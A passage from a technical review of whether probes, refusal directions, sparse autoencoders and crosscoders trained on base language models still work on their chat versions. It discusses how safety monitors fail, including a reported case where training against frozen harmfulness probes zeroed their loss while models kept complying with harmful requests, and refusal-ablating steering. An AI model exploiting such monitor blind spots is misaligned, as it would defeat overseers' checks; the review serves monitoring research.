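### What a map can carry

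If post-training has rotated a direction, a map between the models may correct for it. Armstrong and colleagues tested such maps on all 110 ordered pairs of eleven chat models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and then on four base models. They used the maps to transfer a refusal direction, a direction that picks out correct answers, and a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Fitting a map requires only the activations of both models on the same prompts, without labels.

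The maps use *ridge regression*. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the source's and the target's activations on the training prompts, after subtracting their averages. The method chooses the matrix $W$ that minimises $\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$, where the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ small. The solution is

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

and a source direction $\delta$, written as a row, becomes $\delta W$ in the target.

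The penalty has a price. Let the training prompts vary by an amount $s_i$ along their $i$-th principal axis, and let $a_i$ be the component of $\delta$ along that axis. The map first multiplies this component by $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$. It keeps nearly all of the component if the prompts vary a lot along the axis, and loses it completely if they do not vary there at all. The *coverage score* is the share of the direction's length that remains:

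$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}.$$

Armstrong and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. Suppose that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, with matrix $A$, plus a constant and random noise. Then the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the expected native one satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|A\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|\delta A\|} \ge 1.$$

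The factor $\kappa$ is large when $A$ shrinks this direction much more than others. As an invented example, suppose $\delta$ has components 0.8 and 0.6, and the map keeps 99% of the first and 10% of the second. The coverage is then 0.79. If the two models represent everything identically, then $\kappa = 1$ and the error is bounded by 37°. The actual error is about 33°, all of it from the choice of training prompts.

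The experiments between chat models fit this account. A map trained on 5,400 ordinary questions had a coverage of 0.88 for the refusal direction and recovered 54% of its native effect. When the researchers added 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions to the training prompts, coverage rose to 0.995 and recovery to 102%. Across all refusal runs, recovery averaged 99% where coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% where it was below 0.8. Coverage alone is not enough to predict which source model will work best with a given map, because that also depends on $\kappa$.

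Fitting the map on prompts about the right subject is not always enough. The map fitted on the ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer, but the map was fitted on questions alone. A map fitted on plain text could fail in the same way for a monitor applied to the last token of a chat template.

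Only four of the pairs in the study consist of a base model and its own chat version. The table shows average recovery when the researchers carried a tool from the base model to that chat version. A negative value means results were worse with the tool than without it.

| Tool | Map from ordinary questions | Map with relevant prompts added | Random direction, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, ARC | 44% | 80% | −132% |
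| Correct answers, TruthfulQA | 85% | 99% | −19% |
| Sentiment | 90% | 101% | −3% |

In every combination that involved a base model, including transfers to other model families, average recovery with relevant prompts was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC. The lowest ARC figure comes from transfers between two base models. All of these results come from a single random seed and plain-text prompts.

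The base model's labels are therefore reusable for these two kinds of tool. But high recovery is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than Armstrong and colleagues suggest. They write that the transfer of refusal shows the mechanism corresponds. However, a map fitted on harmful and harmless instructions learns where each kind is represented in the target model. The mapped difference is therefore close to the target's own difference of means, even if the source model never uses that difference to refuse. The 54% obtained with a map fitted on ordinary questions is stronger evidence, because that map was not fitted on the two kinds of instruction.

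Mapping a refusal direction also saves almost no work. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, the carried direction recovered 103% of the native effect, and a direction recomputed in the target model from the same prompts recovered 97%. Mapping is more useful when labels are hard to get. On ARC, using the carried direction was equivalent to having about 25 labelled questions in the target model.

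### Rotation without loss of accuracy

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on four base models to separate unsafe from safe prompts, then applied them unchanged, without a map, to the developers' chat versions of those models. The 450 training prompts came from XSTest, in which both classes contain the same alarming words. One safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process.

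He scored the probes by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. He also measured the angle between the two models' difference-of-means directions.

| Base model | Probe on base model | Same probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
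| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probes worked about as well as before, and only slightly worse than new ones. Tsatsos got similar results with reasoning models that DeepSeek made from the same bases by *distillation*, here meaning training on solutions written by a stronger model. The directions in these models had rotated by 31° to 35°, but AUC changed by at most 0.011.

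A rotation of 30° sounds large, but a probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along $w$. If the difference between the classes turns by $\theta$ away from $w$, the part along $w$ shrinks to $\cos\theta$ of its old size, or 87% at 30°. Suppose the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, whose means lie $d'$ spreads apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

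where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to $d' = 2.09$. Reducing this to 87% gives 1.81 and an AUC of 0.90, so even the full effect of a 30° rotation costs only three points.

In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82–86% that the angles predict. Some of the rotation was apparently perpendicular to $w$, where it has no effect on the score. This explanation is less certain for the chat models, whose results fell both above and below the prediction. Testing a transferred probe is much more reliable than judging it by the angle between the two directions.

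What the probes detect is less clear. On XSTest they clearly beat the best classifier that used only the text of the prompt, which scored 0.728. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the base-model probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes may therefore be partly detecting alarming wording. A model learns to represent wording in pretraining and is unlikely to lose that representation later, so a probe for it could still work after post-training even if the mechanism for refusing changed completely.

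### Probes that go out of date

Other kinds of training have reduced probes' accuracy much more. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a probe through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their prompts assign a task to each of several names and later ask for one name's task, which the probe reads from the residual stream. A probe frozen on the base model fell from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4%, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest may remain because the model no longer represents some of the information, or represents it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The result comes from a single training run, and the probe did not test for a safety property.

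Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. Tsatsos left out the reinforcement-learning checkpoints available for his base models because their activations had barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals. The name of a training method is therefore a poor predictor of how far a probe will drift.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small models decayed almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The information was still there, since a linear map with an offset, fitted without labels on activations from before and after that training, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the drift, so only rotating the old direction would not have been enough. Dingeto cites concurrent work with the same result in models of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

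Developers can also spoil a probe by training against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that using frozen harmfulness probes as the training signal drove the probes' loss to zero, but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Newly fitted probes still detected harmfulness. If a developer has used a base-model probe anywhere in post-training, the probe's readings on the finished chat model are therefore poor evidence of safety.

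### Error rates and side effects

A developer who uses a probe as a monitor also has to choose a threshold, and thresholds carry over less well than AUC. If post-training raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of prompts and the AUC stay the same, but more prompts cross the threshold. In Tsatsos's results with distilled models, for example, probes at the default threshold flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. AUC on the same benchmark changed by no more than 0.042.

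A threshold can fail on new prompts even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the base models it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. To support a monitoring claim, a developer therefore has to measure the monitor's error rates on the chat model in realistic conversations, unless a proven limit on how far the activations moved guarantees those rates. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 299 typical harmless conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. The developer needs a similar number of harmful cases to estimate how many the monitor misses.

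A probe's labels must also match the claim it is used to support. Tsatsos's labels mark which requests a model should refuse, and he did not measure whether the models refused them. After calibration on the chat model, his probes could support a claim about detecting harmful requests. Predicting whether the chat model will comply would require labels on its replies.

There is even less evidence that interventions carry over from base to chat models. Armstrong and colleagues never steered with their correctness and sentiment tools, so those recovery figures apply only to reading. They steered with refusal directions, but transferred these only between chat models. A developer who wants to use a base-model direction still has to test it in the chat model and compare it with the chat model's own direction and with random directions.

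Counting refusals is not enough for that test. Joad and colleagues found that stronger steering also made models refuse more benign requests. In Gemma-2-27B, ablating the model's own refusal direction made every reply repetitive, and Armstrong and colleagues excluded it from that comparison. When Zhong and Li's persona direction nearly eliminated refusal in Llama, 56% of the replies were incoherent and 42% complied with the request, but the refusal rate alone would have counted both as non-refusals.

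## How well base-trained sparse autoencoders reconstruct chat-model activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands or millions of directions without the chosen concept and labelled examples that a probe or steering vector needs, so researchers can use it to look for mechanisms that nobody has named yet. But training SAEs takes a lot of compute, which encourages researchers to reuse them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, nearly all of them for base models, and making them took over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reused an SAE that had learned 2.1 million features from the GPT-4o base model and pretraining text, applying it to conversations with post-trained versions. This is justified only if an SAE trained on the base model can reconstruct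 the post-trained model's activations.

### What an SAE computes and how researchers score it

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps only the $K$ largest, and in the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope it keeps those above a threshold learned for each feature. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

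$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0,$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of nonzero strengths and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one.

Researchers usually report that number, averaged over tokens, because an SAE can nearly always reconstruct better by using more features. They also report the *fraction of variance unexplained*,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb E\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb E\|x-\bar x\|^2},$$

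where $\bar x$ is the average activation. Explained variance is $1-\mathrm{FVU}$, and it is negative when the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average.

Reconstructing chat-model activations with a base-trained sparse autoencoder is a stricter test than applying a base-trained probe. If a direction turns by 30° between the two models, the probe keeps 87% of its signal, while a reconstruction using only the old direction misses $\sin^2 30° = 25\%$ of the variance along the new one. Other features in the autoencoder could make up the difference.

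The third measure concerns the model's output. Researchers replace $x$ with $\hat x$ in the middle of a run, which they call *splicing in* the SAE, and let the later layers continue. Let $H$ be the average loss on the next token, as in pretraining. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the usual formula for the *loss recovered*, which can be written as

$$\frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{clean}}}.$$

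Here $H_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero.

### Separating the text from the model

When an SAE moves from a base model reading web pages to an assistant in conversation, both the text and the model change. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used a design that separates the two:

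| SAE | Model | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-trained | Base | Web | Starting point |
| Base-trained | Base | Chat | Effect of the new text |
| Base-trained | Chat | Chat | Further effect of the new model |
| Chat-trained | Chat | Chat | Ceiling |

In the tests, switching to the new text raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and switching to the new model raised it by another 2–3%, so most of the loss in reconstruction quality would have occurred without any post-training.

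The text used to train an SAE also affects how well it reconstructs activations. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than the matching Gemma Scope SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. The ceiling in the table therefore combines two advantages, since that SAE was trained on the chat model's activations and those activations came from conversations. To isolate the effect of post-training, a researcher has to train the base and chat SAEs on the same text.

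### The first transfer tests

In 2024, researchers did this for three model families. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of each base model and one on the same layer of its chat version, all on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Then they spliced both SAEs into the chat model and ran it on the Pile without a chat template. These are the results after they excluded tokens with unusually large activations:

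| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active features | Added loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Base | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Chat | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Base | 219 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Chat | 60 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |

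"SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models" concludes that SAEs trained on a base model usually transfer to the chat model. For Mistral, the base-trained and chat-trained SAEs do recover almost the same share of the loss, but this measure has a very forgiving baseline. It compares each SAE with setting the activation to zero, which gives Mistral a loss of 10.37, the same as guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Almost any reconstruction does better than that. The increase in loss is about a quarter larger with the base-trained SAE than with the chat-trained one. The base-trained SAE also explains 8 percentage points less of the variance while using more features.

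The Qwen results are stranger, because the base-trained SAE explains much less variance but adds less loss. This may be because the chat model predicts web text worse than the base model does (a loss of 2.99 against 2.29). A reconstruction that pulls its activations back towards those of the base model could improve its predictions by undoing some of the post-training. Consistent with this explanation, the base-trained SAE lowered the chat model's loss on users' instructions from 4.20 to 3.69. Lieberum and colleagues later saw similar reductions in Gemma 2, and point out that post-training does not teach a model to predict what users write. So a low loss on such text is poor evidence that the SAE has preserved what is specific to the chat model. It would be better to compare the chat model's output probabilities with and without the SAE, whatever the next token was.

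Loss is more informative on the model's own replies. The researchers had Mistral's chat version answer about 50 instructions, always choosing the most probable token, and spliced in the SAEs only at the reply tokens. Loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat-trained SAE and to 0.49 with the base-trained one. These losses correspond to a (geometric) average probability per reply token of about 85% before the splice, 63% with the chat-trained SAE and 61% with the base-trained one. Both SAEs still recovered more than 97% of the loss by the usual formula. Which model the SAE was trained on made little difference, but both SAEs considerably worsened the chat model's predictions of its own replies.

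### Outlier tokens and Gemma 1

The excluded tokens were under 1% of the total. Many were start-of-text markers, and in Mistral's chat version nearly half were line breaks. With these tokens included, the variance explained by the base-trained SAE fell from 60.9% to 32.2% in Mistral and from 59.2% to −160% in Qwen.

Leaving out a few odd tokens may matter because they include the markers and line breaks that make up chat templates. Loos and Eberle's cache experiments suggest that an SAE that fails on these tokens could fail exactly where post-training has attached a behaviour.

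The researchers repaired the outliers by continuing to train Mistral's base SAE on 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. On all tokens, the repaired SAE explained 65.4% of the variance, close to the 69.4% of the chat-trained one. They did not check whether its features were still as interpretable, so a developer who does this can't assume the old labels still apply.

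Sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 1 failed to reconstruct the chat version's activations accurately, even without the outliers. The researchers attributed this to an unusually large difference between the two versions' weights.

A follow-up project tested narrower fine-tunes and again found mixed results. Splicing in a base-trained SAE added 0.16 to the loss in a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics. In a version of Gemma 1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, it added 4.21, compared with 0.51 in the base model. The Python version was fine-tuned from Gemma's chat model, so it was two rounds of training away from the base. The similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same tokens predicted these results fairly well. The activations were almost parallel in Mistral, but had an average cosine similarity of only 0.66 in Gemma. Measuring this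 similarity doesn't require an SAE, so it is a useful first check, though two pairs of models are not enough to set a threshold.

The project also compared individual features by correlating their strengths in the base and fine-tuned models over the same text. In Mistral the average correlation was 0.96. In Gemma it was 0.39, but about a tenth of the sampled features still correlated above 0.8. Some features can therefore keep responding to much the same tokens even when the SAE as a whole reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations very poorly. All of these tests used the SAEs' original training text, not the mathematics problems or code that the fine-tuned models are meant for.

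### Real replies and deeper layers

Lieberum and colleagues tested transfer on more realistic text. They trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using ordinary documents wrapped in the chat template, to compare with their base-trained SAEs. They then had the chat model write 1,024 replies and used both kinds of SAE to reconstruct its activations on those replies. The base-trained SAEs added almost as little loss as the chat-trained ones, but the gap in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was larger.

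They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the old features activate, and also adds some chat-specific features with little effect on next-token prediction. The base-trained SAE would miss the new features, which would raise FVU but hardly affect the loss. They say this is a guess. It is also not very reassuring for safety, because a feature can have little effect on the average next token and still determine whether the model helps with a dangerous request.

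Layer depth may matter too. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Dream-7B, a *diffusion language model*, which starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They spliced base-trained and chat-trained SAEs into its instruction-tuned version at six layers. The two kinds behaved almost identically from layer 1 to layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base-trained SAE added more loss than the chat-trained one, especially on the model's own replies.

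Wang, Jiang and colleagues infer that the base model's deepest layer lacks directions that instruction-following needs. But the activations there may only have shifted or changed in scale, which would also damage the reconstruction and would be much easier to correct. Their variance scores can also be inflated, because they divide the error by the average of $\|x\|^2$ instead of the variance. If the squared length of the average activation is nine times the variance, an SAE that always outputs this average would score 90% on their measure and 0% on the standard one.

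It is unclear whether ordinary chat models have the same problem in their last layers. The 2024 tests used middle layers, and the deepest SAEs in the Gemma 2 comparison were about three-quarters of the way through the network. These results therefore don't justify claims about features near the output.

### How a good average can hide a failure

Suppose post-training creates a feature that marks a request as dangerous, and that it is active on one token in 10,000. When active, it adds a vector of squared length 50 to the stream, while the variance of the activations is 100. Now suppose that a base-trained SAE misses this feature completely. (All of these numbers are invented.) The average squared error grows by

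$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 50 = 0.005,$$

so FVU rises by 0.005 percentage points. Suppose also that without the feature the model starts to comply instead of refusing, which raises the loss by 2 on each of those tokens. The average loss then rises by 0.0002. On Mistral's scale, the loss recovered would fall by about 0.002 percentage points.

No published comparison would detect this, even though the SAE would fail every time on the inputs that a safety team cares about. In Mistral, the base-trained SAE added 0.02 more loss than the chat-trained one, and a hundred such features could go unnoticed within that difference. Their combined effect on variance would be half a percentage point, out of a measured gap of more than 8.

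The remedy is to test on inputs that activate the feature. If half the tokens in a test set carry the feature, missing it adds 25 to the average squared error instead of 0.005. This only works for dangers someone has thought of, and it requires prompts that activate the feature in the chat model.

A failure can also disappear from the average because it affects a direction along which activations vary little. For any unit vector $v$ that carries a share $w$ of the variance,

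$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_v + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_v$ counts only the component along $v$. If a refusal direction carries 0.1% of the variance, an SAE could lose everything along it and explain only 0.1 percentage points less. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use this formula for the opposite case, in which a few enormous values put nearly all the variance along one direction. Their SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Before comparing explained variance across models, it is therefore worth checking how much of it comes from a single direction.

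*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Gemma Scope's base-trained SAEs with copies trained further on conversations. On web text, the two recovered similar amounts of loss. When the researchers passed the refusal direction through them, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.98 with the chat-trained copies and 0.86 with the base-trained SAEs. Even after the best rescaling, a cosine of 0.86 leaves 26% of the direction's squared length unexplained, compared with 4% at 0.98, though the paper describes the difference as slight.

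How well an SAE reconstructs chat-model activations may depend largely on its training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on the chat version of Qwen1.5-0.5B. The one trained on web text could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few interpretable features. The one trained on conversations did better and also found more useful features for steering refusal. Even an SAE trained on the chat model itself can therefore represent a behaviour poorly if its training text rarely elicits that behaviour.

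### From reconstruction to claims about features

Even an accurate reconstruction on the right inputs is little evidence about the individual features, because different sets of features can add up to the same activation. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. In Qwen2.5-7B, on average 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another SAE. They trace this to the dominant direction, which each SAE had built from its own set of features. When they removed that direction before training, most of the important features recurred across SAEs.

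SAEs with equal scores can also differ in how useful their features are. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a standard SAE for Qwen3-8B and a redesigned one were practically tied on explained variance and loss. But when researchers used a single feature to identify a concept, they were 67% accurate with the standard SAE and about 81% accurate with the redesigned one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with ones in which some parts stay frozen at random values. The frozen versions matched the trained ones on loss, although they explained less variance. An SAE can therefore largely preserve the model's predictions using feature directions it never learned.

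Good reconstruction therefore justifies using a base-trained SAE as a tool on the chat model, at the layer and on the kind of text where someone has measured it. By itself, it doesn't support any claim about what a feature does in the chat model. Suppose a base-model study labelled one feature "the user has named an answer". The SAE might explain 95% of the chat model's variance even if this feature now responds to any capital letter or has no effect on the later layers. Even a claim that the feature is present in the chat model would still require intervening on it there.

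Poor reconstruction is more conclusive, at least as evidence against a claim that the chat model lacks some feature. Even with outlier tokens excluded, the base-trained SAE left 39% of the variance in the activations of Mistral's chat version unexplained, and the chat-trained SAE left 31%. If a developer searches all the features of either SAE and finds none for deception, the search has not covered whatever the model represents in the unexplained variance.

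## Whether features keep their meaning and their role

Before reusing a base-model feature's label in the chat model, researchers need to know whether the chat model still has the feature's direction, whether the same inputs activate the feature, and whether it affects the output in the same way. Each question needs its own test, because post-training could keep the direction but change which inputs activate the feature, or keep both while later layers stop using it.

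Applying one SAE to both models fixes the feature directions in advance, so only the inputs that activate each feature and the feature's effects can differ. Researchers who train a separate SAE on each model have to match up the features before comparing them, because each SAE stores its features in an arbitrary order.

### Matching features from separate SAEs

The simplest method pairs features whose directions have a high cosine similarity, which works as long as post-training has not turned them much. Researchers can also run both models on the same text and pair features whose strengths rise and fall together. For feature $i$ of the base model's SAE and feature $j$ of the chat model's, the measure is

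$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_x\big(z_i^{\text{base}}(x),\, z_j^{\text{chat}}(x)\big).$$

Matching features by how strongly their activations correlate can pair them even after a rotation, but the result depends on the text. If every opinion in the test prompts begins with "I think", a feature for the user's opinion and a feature for those two words will correlate almost perfectly, though they would not in ordinary conversation.

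Matching features by their effect takes more work. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two chat models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to convert a feature's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction and had a language model rate the similarity of the resulting behaviours from 1 to 5. Their *exclusivity score* is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the map failed to carry the effect over.

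They consider such a score strong evidence that only one model has the feature. But a map can also fail because its training text didn't cover the feature's direction, as happened when Armstrong and colleagues mapped a refusal direction using ordinary questions. Prompts are a further problem when comparing a base model with its chat version, because the base model may not answer as an assistant.

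All these comparisons need a baseline, because SAEs with different random starts can differ even on the same model, as Delisle and Tan found. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random start. They matched features between SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's vectors and once on the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

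Two SAEs trained on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%. So a base SAE and a chat SAE could share only 30% of their features even if post-training changed none of the model's features.

The unmatched features are often meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model identified with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the feature. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

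The baseline also depends on how researchers initialize and train the SAEs. Overlap was higher with fewer features and longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs and a different training method, found that over 90% of features were shared. All the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same random numbers, which Paulo and Belrose think probably explains why other researchers could match features so well between its layers.

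For a fair comparison, a researcher could therefore train two SAEs on the base model and one on the chat model, using the same text and settings but different random starts. Suppose the two base SAEs share 30% of their features with each other and 27% with the chat SAE. Only the difference of 3 percentage points could be due to post-training.

### One dictionary for both models

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching problem by learning one list of features, or *dictionary*, for both models at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. In the version for comparing a base model with its chat version, it takes both models' activations on the same text and gives each feature $j$ a single strength $f_j(x)$ but two directions:

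$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base direction should shrink to nothing because it does not help to reconstruct the base model's activations. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

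A value near 0.5 marks a shared feature, and a value above 0.9 marks a *chat-only* one.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder in the usual way on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 features labeled "chat-only", but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

The cause is the *L1 penalty*, which keeps the number of active features low by adding a cost to the training loss:

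$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

This penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $b$ to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs a length $p$ of it. Ignoring all other features, the loss is $(b-p)^2 + \lambda p$, which is lowest at $p = b - \lambda/2$, or at $p = 0$ if $b$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ and invented lengths of 0.4 in the base model and 1.6 in the chat model, the crosscoder reconstructs nothing in the base model and 1.1 in the chat model. The feature then looks chat-only, although the base model has the concept at a quarter of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

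The penalty also stays the same when a feature is split in two. A shared feature adds $f(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the penalty, and two separate features, one for each model, add exactly the same total. The crosscoder may therefore store one concept twice, as a base-only and a chat-only feature. The researchers found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1. They call this *latent decoupling*, a term that also covers cases in which several base features together represent the same concept as the supposedly chat-only one.

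Their test, *Latent Scaling*, looks for the chat-only feature in the base model's activations. It finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits a target $y$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|^2.$$

The test for shrinkage sets $y$ to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and the test for decoupling sets it to the part that it did reconstruct. The researchers divide each $\beta$ by the corresponding value for the chat model to get an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio. When they compute the chat model's error, they leave the feature's own contribution in it. In the invented example, the error ratio is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, which is the concept's correct relative strength in the base model. They call a feature chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is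 below 0.5. In the real crosscoder, some chat-only features had error ratios of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features.

The correction is to replace the penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens. With an average of 100 active features per token, a batch of 1,000 tokens has 100,000 places for active features. A short base direction no longer adds to a penalty, and splitting a concept into two features uses two places instead of one. Most chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, and $\Delta_j$ correlated with the error ratio at 0.87 and with the reconstruction ratio at 0.73. The original problem also occurred with Llama 3 models and in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained.

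### What chat-only features contribute

Minder and colleagues tested whether the chat-only features matter for behaviour by adding the features' contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's later layers. They measured how far the next-token probabilities remained from the chat model's own using *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

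They took the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_j$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. Near the start of the reply, where the two models differ most, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between the models and the less specific half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the less specific half did better than the more specific half, but ranking the features by Latent Scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. This is good evidence that the corrected measure identifies features that affect the chat model, though it comes from small models and a single kind of comparison.

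Some of these features have narrow triggers. One is active when the user asks how to build a bomb but not when the user expresses dislike of French people, and another does the opposite. This fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that refusal involves several directions. Many of the features also depend on the chat format, and 40% of all the features have most of their activations on the template's markers. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at those markers closed the gap at least as well as adding the more specific half of the features.

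The whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start of the reply but only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. A list of chat-only features therefore leaves out much of what post-training changed, however well researchers check it.

Crosscoders can also miss features that are exclusive to one model. A feature that helps reconstruct both models lowers the training error for both, so Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that training favours shared features. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two simulated models, crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving some features for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives.

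With the real models, Llama and Qwen, the standard crosscoder found one broad feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, while the version with reserved features found several narrower ones. But this version forces the reserved features to be exclusive, so a zero-length direction is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the concept, and the exclusivity score is needed instead.

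Even a perfectly trained crosscoder gives each feature one strength for both models on each input, so it cannot describe a direction that both models have but use on different inputs. This limitation matters for reusing base-model labels. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a chat-specific feature is a new concept or an old one with new triggers.

### Feature drift

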